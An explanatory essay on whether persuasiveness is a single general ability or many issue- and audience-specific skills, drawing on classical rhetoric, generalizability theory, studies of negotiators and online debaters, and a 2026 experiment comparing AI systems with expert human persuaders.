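# Is persuasiveness one general capability or many audience- and issue-specific skills?

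## What would it mean for persuasiveness to be one capability?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. People usually talk about skill at persuasion as one thing that a person has more or less of, as when they call one politician more persuasive than another. They do the same with conversational AI systems when they ask whether one is "more persuasive than a human", much as they might ask whether it is better at arithmetic. But the word may cover many skills, each tied to an issue, an audience, a medium or a goal, so the best advocate for a vaccine could be bad at raising money.

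If persuasiveness is one capability, the people or AI systems that win a contest on ten policy questions would also win on an eleventh, and would probably do well at selling insurance. If it is many separate skills, we learn only who is good at those ten questions, and we would have to run another contest to find out who can sell insurance.

From here on, the *persuader* is the person or AI system trying to change someone's mind, and the *persuadee* is the person they are trying to persuade.

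The open textbook chapter *Persuasion* defines persuasion as an attempt, which must be intentional but need not succeed. The chapter gives the example of a passer-by who sees someone asleep on a couch in a student lounge and decides to take a nap too. If that counted as persuasion, nearly everything would, so the definition requires intent. Its inclusion of failed attempts matters most for measuring skill. If a canvasser speaks to a hundred people, wins over six and hardens the views of thirty, the canvasser will look gifted if only the six are recorded.

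### How an experiment measures persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design that is now typical. Each online survey participant first rated one of ten UK policy stances by answering three questions on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant answered the same three questions again.

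Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in prior opinions, education, patience with strangers and everything else they bring with them. The control group has a neutral chat, which shows how much agreement would have changed without any persuasion. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that agreement rises from 40 to 55 in the persuaded group and from 40 to 43 in the control group. Three of the persuaded group's 15 points came from answering twice, or from spending a quarter of an hour in a chat window. The *persuasive effect* is the remaining 12 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. In practice, researchers estimate this difference with a regression that adjusts for each persuadee's first answer. On this measure, a group of elite competitive debaters, all of them at least semi-finalists in a major international competition, moved persuadees by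 8.3 pp.

Behaviour can be measured the same way. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and recorded what percentage of it the persuadee donated to Save the Children, so one percentage point was worth a penny.

A persuasive effect is an average, so it can hide one person who moved forty points among several who did not move at all. It also depends on more than the persuader's skill. The 8.3 pp also reflect how settled British opinion was on the ten issues, who signed up for the survey, and how much room the answer scale left for movement. To say anything about the persuader's own ability, one has to separate it from these other influences. People were arguing about whether such an ability exists long before anyone could attempt that separation.

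### The dispute in Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), the title character, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery. When the doctor could not persuade the patient, Gorgias did, using only rhetoric. He claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose the orator. He says the orator would also beat a rival from any other profession, because on any subject an orator can speak more persuasively to a crowd than the expert can.

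It would be hard to make a stronger claim for a general ability than that one kind of persuader would beat every rival on every issue. The patients Gorgias says he persuaded are weak evidence for it. He is reporting his own successes, and he spoke after the doctor had already pleaded with the patient, so the doctor may have contributed to the result. Without a control group, we also can't know how many patients would have agreed by the next day without him.

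Socrates asks whether "a multitude" means people who are ignorant of medicine, and Plato has Gorgias agree that the orator will not be more convincing than the doctor to those who know medicine. Gorgias can then still claim that the orator is more convincing than the expert on any issue, but only to audiences who don't know the subject.

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates says that a serious teacher of rhetoric must find out whether the soul is of one kind or many, classify the kinds of soul and of speech, and explain why a certain kind of speech persuades one kind of soul but not another. The student must then recognise these types in practice, or the lessons are useless. Socrates denies that any single speech works on everybody, but a student who mastered his programme would succeed with every audience by giving each a different speech. A persuader's ability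 can therefore be general even if each message is highly specialised, and evidence that different people respond to different messages does not by itself count against general persuasive ability.

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defended a general art of persuasion but limited what it promised. He defines rhetoric, in W. Rhys Roberts's translation, as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". Medicine can persuade people about health, and geometry about magnitudes, but rhetoric works on almost any subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002), Plato had criticized this generality in the *Gorgias*, arguing that a real art needs a subject of its own, while Aristotle saw it as a strength because rhetoric, like the practice of argument in general, is useful in every field when it isn't tied to one.

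But the general ability Aristotle describes is the ability to see what might persuade. He doesn't define the art by its success, and he compares the orator with a physician, who can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even a complete master of rhetoric will fail with some audiences, because no speaker can remove an audience's bias, partisanship, stubbornness or corruption. This makes it hard to infer a speaker's ability from how far people moved, since a good case before a stubborn audience may move them exactly as far as a poor case before a pliable one. Experimenters can address this problem by testing many persuaders on the same audiences.

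Aristotle leaves room for specialists too. He says some orators are better with examples and others with enthymemes, compressed arguments in which the hearers supply a missing premise. He also separates lines of argument that apply equally to conduct, nature and politics from those that belong to one subject, and remarks that the more correctly speakers handle their particular subject, the further they get from pure rhetoric. Someone arguing about water pricing therefore uses both general lines of argument and knowledge of water pricing, but Aristotle had no way to find out how much each contributes to the speaker's success.

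### Three meanings of "general"

People who call persuasiveness a general ability may mean any of three things, and arguments about it often go wrong by shifting between them. The first claim, about rankings, is that the same persuaders do best everywhere. Those who do best on immigration also do best on vaccines, with both young and old audiences. Gorgias claimed this of orators. The second, about mechanism, is that attempts succeed for the same reason on every issue, whether that reason is supplying relevant facts or seeming honest. The third, about learning, is that practice on one task transfers to others, so a persuader who gets better at arguing for a tax also gets better at asking for donations.

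Any of these can hold without the other two. Suppose that only relevant facts ever change anyone's mind. A nurse who knows about vaccines will be more persuasive than a surveyor on that issue, while a surveyor who knows about housing will be more persuasive than the nurse on housing. The mechanism is the same on both issues, but the ranking reverses. Now suppose that the ideal student of the *Phaedrus* is the most persuasive speaker with every audience, but for different reasons each time. The student gives an accountant figures, tells a grandmother a story, and stays silent with a man who wants to persuade himself by talking. The ranking is stable, but no single mechanism explains it, unless "doing whatever works" counts as a mechanism, which would make the claim of a single mechanism empty.

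Whether training on one issue improves persuasion on others is a separate question from whether the same people persuade best on every issue. If the leading persuader leads because of a quick mind and an easy manner, the ranking will hold on every issue, but a week spent memorising rebuttals about nuclear power will not help anybody argue about school uniforms. Conversely, a course in careful listening might raise every trainee's score by two points on every issue, while the rankings still differ between issues as much as before.

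Each of these claims needs different evidence. To test the claim about rankings, researchers need results for the same persuaders on several issues or with several audiences. To test the claim about mechanism, they have to vary the suspected ingredient deliberately and check whether the persuasive effect rises and falls with it across several issues. To test transfer, they must train persuaders on one task, test them on another that the training left out, and compare them with untrained persuaders. Even careful rankings cannot establish transfer, because they record existing differences between persuaders and don't show what would happen if one of them practised.

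The claim about rankings is the one that people usually mean by "one capability", and statisticians have an exact test for it.

### Splitting a result into its parts

Take one persuader, arguing one issue before one audience, and write the persuasive effect as a sum:

> result = overall mean + persuader + issue + audience + interactions + noise

The *overall mean* is the average effect across every persuader, issue and audience in the study. The *persuader* term represents general persuasive ability, and is the persuader's own average across all issues and audiences minus the overall mean. The *issue* term is the same difference calculated for an issue. It is positive for a question on which most people have no firm view, and negative for one on which they made up their minds long ago. The *audience* term is positive for groups that are persuaded more than average, whoever is talking to them.

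An *interaction* is the amount by which a persuader does better or worse with a particular issue or audience than those averages would predict. A persuader whose own average is 2 points above the mean, on an issue that is also 2 points above the mean, should score 4 points above it. If the result is reliably 7 points above, the extra 3 are the interaction between this persuader and this issue. Persuaders can interact with audiences in the same way, or with combinations of issue and audience, as when a speaker is good on housing only when the listeners are pensioners. *Noise* is whatever changes when the same persuader argues the same issue to the same sort of people again. Researchers can add similar terms for the medium (text, speech, video) and the goal (an opinion, a vote, a donation).

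Persuasiveness is one capability, in the sense of a consistent ranking, to the degree that the persuader term is large compared with the interactions that involve the persuader. The issue and audience terms have no bearing on it, because they raise or lower everybody together. This last point is easy to accept and easy to forget, and a small example helps. Three imaginary persuaders argue the same two issues, with no noise at all:

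| Persuader | Easy issue | Hard issue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who tested only A would see 12 points on one issue and 6 on the other, and might well report that A's skill is specific to the first. But everybody does half as well on the hard issue. The order is A, B, C both times, and a campaign that wanted the best persuader for either would hire A. Now change the second column:

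| Persuader | Easy issue | Second issue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

A beats C on one issue but loses to C on the other, which is a *rank reversal*. A still leads C by an average of 2 points, but that average is a poor guide to how they compare on either issue.

The issues differ by the same amount in both tables, averaging 8 and 4. If we square each result's distance from the overall mean of 6 and add up the squares, the total is 64 in both tables, and the difference between the issues accounts for 24 of it. Of the remaining 40, persuaders account for 36 and interactions for 4 in the first table, and these figures are reversed in the second. So we can't tell whether persuasiveness is general just from learning that a campaign, or an AI system, moved opinion by 12 points on one subject and by 4 on another. That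 takes at least two persuaders and two issues, with every persuader arguing every issue, which statisticians call a crossed design.

The first table contains an interaction even though the order never changes. The averages predict a result of 11 for A on the easy issue (the mean of 6, plus 3 for being A, plus 2 for the easy issue), but A's result is 12. The prediction is one point too low because it assumes that a hard issue takes the same number of points off everyone, whereas here it halves everyone's effect. An analyst who worked with ratios would find no interaction. Mild interactions like this can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and the ends of a 0–100 scale may produce some of their own. A rank reversal is more robust, because no rescaling can turn 2 against 6 into a win for A as long as larger numbers still mean more persuasion.

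### How many issues it takes

Real studies fall between the two tables, so researchers need a number for how general the ranking is. They can use one from educational testing, treating persuaders as pupils and issues as exam questions. For much of the twentieth century, testers divided a pupil's score into a true score and a single error term. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach et al., 1972) called that scheme "just a little too tidy" for real data. Its replacement, generalizability theory, separately estimates the error from each source, such as the choice of questions or the harshness of the marker. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) applied the method to individual performance in military jobs. This is closer to persuasion because people face varied tasks and an employer wants to know who is good at the work.

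The figures are variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The persuader variance measures how widely persuaders differ in general ability, and the interaction variance measures how much their results jump about from issue to issue once the difficulty of the issues is out of the way. Leaving noise aside, the *generalizability coefficient* is

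> persuader variance / (persuader variance + interaction variance / number of issues)

The coefficient runs from 0, when there are no general differences between persuaders, to 1, when persuaders differ and the gaps between them are the same size on every issue. It is the correlation researchers should expect between persuaders' average scores on one set of issues and their averages on a new set of the same size. For the first table above, the standard formulas give a persuader variance of 8 and an interaction variance of 2, so the coefficient for a single issue is 0.80. It is below 1, even though the order never changes, because A leads C by 8 points on the easy issue and by only 4 on the hard one. For the second table, the estimated persuader variance is negative, which statisticians treat as zero, so the coefficient is also zero.

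Suppose that the persuader variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 4, so that four fifths of the variance between persuaders on any one issue is specific to that issue. The coefficient is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 with one issue and 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71 with ten. It rises even though the persuaders' skills are just as specific as before, because their issue-specific strengths and weaknesses tend to cancel out in the average, while the small general difference remains. With enough issues, the coefficient gets arbitrarily close to 1, provided that the persuader variance is not zero.

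The two figures lead to very different advice. Suppose one persuader is one standard deviation above average in general ability and another is one below, with the same variances as before and normal distributions. The weaker one wins about 24% of the time on a single new issue, but only about once in 80 times on an average over ten issues. A ten-issue tournament will therefore produce much the same winners each time, and its organisers will have some reason to think they have found the best persuaders. But a charity that hires one of the winners for a single cause will be disappointed more often than the tournament led it to expect. When a study reports a stable ranking, it matters how many issues went into it and what the coefficient would be for one.

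The formula leaves out issue difficulty because it doesn't affect how persuaders rank, but difficulty does matter for predicting the size of an effect. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of NCME teaching slides, gives a second measure, the index of dependability, for decisions about absolute levels. If issues in the example had a variance of 5, that index for ten issues would be 1 / (1 + 0.9) = 0.53, compared with 0.71 for rankings. We can therefore be fairly sure that one persuader will beat another on the next issue but have little idea whether the winner will move people by 3 points or by 13.

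The formula also assumes that the issues tested are a fair sample of the issues one cares about. Results from ten policy stances can support a conclusion about an eleventh, but not about raising money or calming a frightened patient, however high the coefficient, because the pool of issues included neither. Hackenburg and colleagues let their debaters vote for the ten stances they expected to argue most persuasively. This favored the humans and suited the study's purpose, but it means the ten stances are not a random sample.

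In practice, it takes several conversations for every pairing of persuader and issue to tell whether a persuader suits an issue, because any single conversation may go well by chance. The 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations on ten issues, or about 18 each and fewer than two per issue on average. The study's main regression has terms for persuader, persuadee and issue but none for the pairing of an individual persuader with an issue, so it treats any such fit as noise. This does no harm when estimating how persuasive the average debater is, but it leaves little evidence about whether individual debaters are specialists.

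### Which persuaders are in the pool

On this account, general ability consists of differences between persuaders, so it depends on which persuaders are compared. If everyone in a study is equally able, the persuader variance and the coefficient are both zero, even if all of them would be far more persuasive than the rest of the population on any subject.

The debaters are close to this case. Within the classes of human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in their first two studies, the pooled standard deviation between individuals was only 0.7 pp, and the estimate for elite debaters was zero. Each debater had 18 noisy conversations, so they may still have differed by amounts too small to detect. The gap between the debaters and the AI systems in the same research was much larger, at 4.6 pp in the AI systems' favour.

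Applying the formula to these figures also requires an interaction variance. The study reports none for individuals, so the value of 2 used here is an assumption. Among persuaders who differ by a standard deviation of 0.7, the persuader variance is 0.49 and the coefficient for one issue is 0.49 / 2.49, or about 0.20. If half the pool are debaters and the other half are AI systems that differ among themselves just as little, the gap between the halves adds 2.3 squared, or 5.29, to the persuader variance. The coefficient then rises to 5.78 / 7.78, or about 0.74, even though no one in the pool has become less specialised. The lower figure applies to a campaign choosing among debaters, which would do well to ask who knows the issue, while the higher figure applies to a campaign deciding between a debater and an AI system.

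## Are some people more persuasive than others in every setting?

Elite debaters are an unusually uniform group. Persuasiveness probably varies more in the general population, since most people can name an acquaintance who talks others into things and another who never does. Testing whether the persuasive acquaintance would do equally well on any issue, with any audience, requires the crossed design, in which the same people argue several issues before several audiences. Researchers have hardly ever used it on human persuaders. Instead, they have looked for the personality traits of persuasive people, observed negotiators with a series of partners, and tracked the records of online debaters. Most of this work doesn't vary the setting enough to separate a general skill from a specific one.

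### Personality and confidence

In a preliminary study for *Source personality and persuasiveness*, Oreg and Sverdlik (2014) asked 66 people to describe the personalities of an imaginary persuasive person and an imaginary unpersuasive one. The descriptions differed in the expected ways, which shows what people think a persuasive person is like. The next study measured actual persuasion in sets of two-person debates with 95 participants. Extraverts were more persuasive, as were people high in openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a liking for new ideas). People high in neuroticism, who are prone to worry and distress, were less persuasive.

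In a third study, with 148 participants, Oreg and Sverdlik manipulated involvement, or how much the issue mattered to the people debating it. Most of the links between traits and persuasiveness reappeared, but only when involvement was low, as they had predicted. According to a common account in psychology, people with little at stake rely on quick cues such as a speaker's ease and energy, while people who care about an issue examine the arguments. If so, an extravert would have an edge when the subject is the office coffee machine, but not when it is the listener's pension.

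This is a mild interaction between persuader and setting, because the links faded without reversing. Oreg and Sverdlik varied involvement, which is one feature of an issue and its audience. Their results describe what kind of person tends to persuade, but not how closely a person's success on one issue matches their success on another. Trait studies can also miss a general ability. Some people might persuade well everywhere for reasons that personality questionnaires don't measure. The traits would then be only weakly linked to success, even though the persuaders' ranking stayed the same across settings.

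An easier method is to ask people how persuasive they are. In 2017, researchers tested just over 400 people with their own short measure of confidence as a persuader. Confidence rose with extraversion and openness and fell with neuroticism, the same pattern as above. It also varied by situation. Women's average rating was 4.11 for informal conversations with people close to them, 3.36 for formal tasks and 2.59 for challenging situations. Men's averages were 4.23, 3.69 and 2.87.

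These ratings are weak evidence of skill, since respondents only imagined the situations and didn't have to persuade anyone. People seldom learn what a listener would have thought without them, so they have little to base a rating on, and those who see themselves favorably will probably report being both outgoing and persuasive. Men rated themselves higher than women in all three situations, but this does not show that men persuade better in any of them. Even if the ratings are accurate, the drop from informal to challenging situations does not show whether the same people are the most persuasive in each.

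### Negotiators who meet several partners

Negotiation researchers searched for similar traits, and for decades most concluded that individual differences hardly mattered. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein trace that consensus to an early narrative review based on limited data. Their meta-analysis found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted how people fared.

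A more direct approach is to ignore traits and check whether the same people keep doing well. In a round-robin, each member of a small group bargains with every other member, so each person has results with several partners. Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues used this method and found that individual differences accounted for 46% of the variation in performance, according to the Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) also found that people negotiating in groups of four behaved consistently from one partner to the next.

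A share of 46% is large for a single human characteristic. But in a round-robin where each pair bargains only once, researchers cannot tell how much of the remaining 54% is luck and how much comes from the match between the two people. They cannot simply repeat a pairing, because the two people would remember their first bargain.

In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) used twins to nearly replicate negotiations without having the same two people meet twice. While one twin negotiated with a series of counterparts, the other negotiated elsewhere with the counterparts' twins in the same order. For example, if Anna bargained with Ben, her twin sister bargained with Ben's twin brother, whom she had not met. If Anna does better against Ben, and her sister does better against his brother, than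 their general records predict, the pairing itself is probably responsible.

Participants in the study by Elfenbein's team haggled over used furniture for cash prizes of $1 to $20, depending on the outcome, according to *Twin peeks* (2018), a report from her university, WashU. Twins performed similarly to each other, as one would expect if people bring some stable ability or style to a negotiation. But the particular pairing of negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For subjective outcomes, such as satisfaction, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as pairings.

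A co-twin is an imperfect copy, so the method probably understates both shares. It probably understates the pairing share more, because that estimate relies on two copies at once. The finding that pairings matter more for money is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of using twins. It also fits the round-robin results. Some people are better bargainers on average, but whom they face still matters a great deal.

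It is uncertain how far findings about negotiation apply to persuasion. A counterpart in a negotiation has a reason to resist and is trying to persuade back, whereas someone in a survey experiment may be happy to hear a new argument. Both designs also vary the audience but keep the issue fixed, so they can't show whether a person who gets a good price for a sofa from every kind of buyer would also be persuasive about immigration.

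### Online debaters and their records

Unlike the negotiation studies, debate websites show people arguing many different subjects over several years. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters’ Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, used the archive of Debate.org, where two users argued in writing and other users voted on the result. They started with 77,595 debates, removed those with a forfeit, no winner or an unusual voting format, and kept only those in which both debaters had completed at least five debates. This left 4,486 debates among 1,284 people.

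To decide who won a debate, Luu and colleagues counted only votes from people who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still rated that debater the more convincing. A simple vote count would have favored debaters with popular positions, because most voters kept their original opinion and tended to vote for the side they already agreed with. The method measures whether debaters earned respect from people who disagreed with them, not whether they changed those people's opinions, and it has no control group.

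To estimate skill, they began with the Elo system from chess. Each debater has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

> chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A debater rated 1900 has a 36% chance of beating one rated 2000. After each debate, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the winner's prior chance of losing, and the loser loses the same number. The weaker debater would therefore gain about 20 points for winning, and the favourite about 12.

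Luu and colleagues then tried to forecast each debate from the two sides' histories, without using the text of the debate itself. They combined the Elo rating with features of each person's earlier writing, including length, emotional words, links, and sentences that joined a hedge ("it seems that") to a word closely tied to one side of the dispute. The combined forecast did better than the rating alone and nearly as well as a model that used the text of the current debate. It did worst when a debater had little history, and 51% of its errors came from debates in which one side had none. People's past debates therefore help predict how they will do in the next one, which would not be the case if success depended only on the occasion.

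The forecasts worked about equally well for politics, religion, philosophy and everything else, which is the closest any of these studies comes to varying the issue. This doesn't show that a good debater is good on every subject, because the debaters chose their subjects. One user picks the topic and another decides whether to accept, and the accepting side won nearly 59% of the time, perhaps partly because it could choose which debates to enter. Suppose that half of the strong debaters argue only about religion and the other half only about politics. Their records would predict religious and political debates equally well, yet each group might lose badly when debating the other's subject. Ruling this out would require comparing the two records of people who debate both subjects, and even they would have chosen both. The audience also varied, but the voters chose which debates to vote on.

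Debaters' skill may also change over time. Luu and colleagues applied each user's final rating to their whole career and found more upsets in the first fifth than in the last, which suggests that the final rating describes beginners poorly. But a final Elo rating gives most weight to recent debates, so it should fit those better even if skill never changed. The text of the debates provides other evidence of change. The 100 highest-rated users wrote longer turns and used more hedged sentences as they went on, while the 100 lowest-rated showed little improvement.

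Debaters may also win for reasons other than their arguments, such as being well connected and so getting a friendlier hearing. *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) found that the best predictions of who succeeds came from combining debaters' language with features of their social interactions on the debate site.

### Skill and standing on ChangeMyView

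ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, is a good place to study whether people persuade through their arguments or their reputation. Posters state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a challenger changes the poster's mind, the poster awards a point called a delta, and the forum shows each challenger's total beside their username. A challenger with 200 deltas may keep winning because of good arguments or because the number impresses people, so repeated wins alone don't show which explanation is right.

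*Influence via Ethos* (2020) tries to separate debaters' skill from other influences on their success, using a seven-year archive of over a million debates. Manzoor (2020) describes the method in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*. The archive covers 143,891 challengers, who succeeded in about 3.5% of their debates. Manzoor estimated each challenger's skill as the share of their earlier debates that they had won. He compared challengers who answered the same post, so that those who chose easier targets would not appear more skilled. He also used a statistical model of the response text to account for what each person wrote.

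Challengers might also get better with time as they collect deltas, which would make the deltas look effective. To address this, Manzoor used the order in which people had replied in earlier debates. By the tenth reply, the poster has less attention to spare and few arguments are still unused, so a person who has often replied late will have fewer deltas than their ability would otherwise have earned. Differences in deltas that result from past lateness are therefore largely unrelated to skill, as long as people who often reply late don't argue differently in ways the other controls miss.

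*Influence via Ethos* estimates that ten extra points of reputation raised the chance of success by 31% over the platform average. Manzoor's talk gives 26%, or 0.91 percentage points, so the size of the effect seems to depend on modelling choices. An extra percentage point in a challenger's past success rate added only 0.16 percentage points. Skilled challengers presumably win by writing better responses, and the model had already taken the text into account, so this figure probably leaves out part of the value of skill.

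Two years later, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, ran an experiment on the forum. From late December 2020 to early March 2021, with the moderators' consent, they hid the delta totals of a random half of 19,965 challengers, all of whom had at least one delta. Hiding the totals had no effect on average, but it had opposite effects on two groups. It lowered the persuasion rate of challengers with 40 or more deltas by 2.3 percentage points, a fall of 41%, and raised the rate of those with 10 to 39 by 1.2 points, or 84%. The 18,892 challengers with fewer than ten deltas did equally well either way. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters who see a middling total think less of the challenger. The two affected groups are small, 844 and 229 people, so the percentages are rough.

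In the same experiment, challengers with one to nine deltas changed 1,224 views in 21,073 attempts (5.8%), and those with a hundred or more changed 377 in 5,471 (6.9%). These rates are per attempt, whereas the experiment averaged over challengers, many of whom presumably made no attempt in those ten weeks. The rates are close enough that most of the difference between someone with over a hundred deltas and someone with five comes from how often each of them tries. The gap in skill could be larger than 1.1 points, because the veterans may take on harder cases. It could also be smaller, because both totals mix challengers with hidden and visible deltas, and the half of the veterans whose high counts were visible may have been helped by them.

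Standing can be mistaken for general ability. People keep their delta totals whether they are arguing about taxes or film endings, so if a high total helps in both threads, its effect will be counted as the persuader's in a variance decomposition. They would lose that advantage in a new forum. The advantage also seems to depend on how closely people are reading. Among the highest-status challengers in the experiment, showing the total helped those who wrote at length more than those who wrote briefly. In Manzoor's archive, reputation mattered less relative to skill when the poster had written a long statement of their opinion, which he takes as a sign of involvement. Oreg and Sverdlik found a similar pattern for personality, which helped only when involvement was low.

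The experiment varied whether the poster could see a number, but not the issue or the poster, although ChangeMyView contains a huge range of both. Practice was also not clearly associated with success in Manzoor's archive. Within the same user, a thousand earlier challenges went with a change of about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of success, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement among debaters on Debate.org, although the two sites reward different things.

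### Social media creators

On both sites, persuaders chose their audiences. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more control over who watched whom. Between August and December 2024, the researchers encouraged some of a panel of 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five creators each on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Depending on the condition, the five came from a pool of 20 progressive creators who mostly covered politics, 20 who mostly avoided it but sometimes made a video about an issue such as climate change, or 20 who were almost entirely non-political. Another group was not assigned any creators. The researchers concentrate on participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators, and who watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

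Both progressive pools moved policy opinions to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the non-political pool, and raised donations to liberal over conservative causes by around ten percentage points. The mostly apolitical creators had slightly larger effects on policy opinions, while the political creators had slightly larger effects on views of the parties and candidates. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but if they held up, they would mean that which kind of creator is more persuasive depends on the goal.

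Comparing individual creators bears more directly on whether persuasiveness is a general ability. Joint tests could not reject the hypothesis that all the creators within a condition had equal effects. However, the estimates have considerable noise, so the tests could have missed differences that were small relative to it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 600 people in one condition have the quiz incentive and each follows five of 20 creators. A typical creator then reaches 150 of them and misses 450. The standard error for comparing these two groups is about 0.09 standard deviations, so a creator's effect would have to differ from the others' by nearly 0.19 to be statistically significant. That is almost twice the measured effect of all five creators together. If five creators jointly move opinion by 0.1, each contributes about 0.02, and one who was twice as persuasive as the rest would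 add only another 0.02. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might halve the standard error, but it would still be too large to detect that difference. To show that creators are equally persuasive, Chmel and colleagues would need an estimate of the spread between them precise enough to exclude differences of that size.

The comparison is harder still because an algorithm gave each participant the five creators in the pool who best matched their interests and preferred platforms. This is a sensible way to get people to watch, and it resembles how they ordinarily find creators, but it meant that a cookery creator mostly reached people who like cookery. Although the experiment included many issues and many kinds of viewer, it didn't send the same creators to contrasting audiences or have them argue the same list of issues. A creator who can persuade anybody would therefore have produced much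 the same results as one who can persuade only keen cooks.

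## Does AI's lead over expert human persuaders hold across people and issues?

Unlike many studies of human persuaders, those by Hackenburg and colleagues did not let individuals choose what to argue about or whom to address. Software matched human and AI persuaders with strangers, and every group argued the same ten UK policy stances. Three of the four studies measured opinions on those stances, and the fourth measured donations. The four studies ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The June 2026 version of the paper was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The 9 November revision added "in text-based dialogue", and this narrower title fits the evidence better.

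The AI persuaders were six commercial systems: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the policy conversations, the researchers told each system to persuade by supplying information. They did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI.

### The human competition

The first study compared AI with random laypeople, selected laypeople and elite debaters. The second brought back 43 of the debaters after coaching, and the third recruited professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The table shows each effect relative to the neutral chat.

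| Persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | Base pay per hour | Notice of the task | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | £12 | none | none |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | £140 | 7 days | none |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | £24 | 4 days | about 13 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | £30 | 21 days | about 5 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | £30 | about 6 weeks | about 25 |
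| AI systems | 6 | 13.9 | – | – | – |

The AI figure is an average over the first two studies, and it varies a little depending on which studies the regression includes. AI's lead over the elite debaters is 4.6 percentage points when the first three studies are pooled and 6.0 points in the first study alone.

The selected laypeople came from a tournament the researchers held beforehand. Over three weeks, 1,154 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, held 9,475 conversations with a separate group of 2,634 people, whom they tried to persuade. After each of four rounds, the researchers estimated how persuasive each competitor was and advanced the best. They invited roughly the top tenth to the first study. Competitors learned only whether they had advanced, not how well each conversation had gone.

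The winners went on to move persuadees by 2.5 pp more than random laypeople did. The study can't separate the effect of talent, which would suggest a general ability that lasts from one conversation to the next, from the effects of pay, notice and practice. The winners earned twice the hourly rate, could win up to £1,000, received a bonus of about £8 per conversation, knew the task four days ahead and had already practised for three hours. No group of randomly chosen laypeople had the same advantages.

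A rough calculation suggests that talent explains at most half of the 2.5 pp gap. Judging by the width of the study's confidence intervals, a persuadee's final answer typically differs from the regression's prediction by about 18 points, so an average over 13 conversations has an error of about 5 points. If laypeople's true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, the pooled figure within groups, the top tenth selected on these averages would be only about 0.2 pp better than the average layperson. With a standard deviation of 2 pp, they would be about 1.3 pp better. The rest of the gap would have to come from money, notice and practice, unless laypeople's abilities vary even more than that.

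Long experience of persuading people made little difference. The elite debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions, and had competed for nine years on average. They spent about eight paid hours preparing, yet moved persuadees only 1.1 percentage points more than the tournament winners did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and did no better than the winners. Skill at debating or fundraising may carry over only partly to typing messages to a stranger, but comparing these groups can't settle that, because their pay and preparation also differed.

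### Individuals, issues and audiences

A group average could hide a few people who beat the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, with two estimates for the debaters who returned. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI average. The method pulls each person's estimate toward the group's average, especially when the person has had fewer conversations. This is sensible with noisy data, but it makes an exceptional person hard to spot.

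When the researchers estimated the effects without this pull, three of the 318 people came out significantly above AI. They point out that chance would produce about 16, but that figure assumes every human is exactly as persuasive as the AI systems. Since most were clearly less persuasive, chance should produce far fewer, so the result doesn't rule out that a few people really do match AI. The study could not reliably identify them because each person had too few conversations, an average of 8 to 25 depending on the group.

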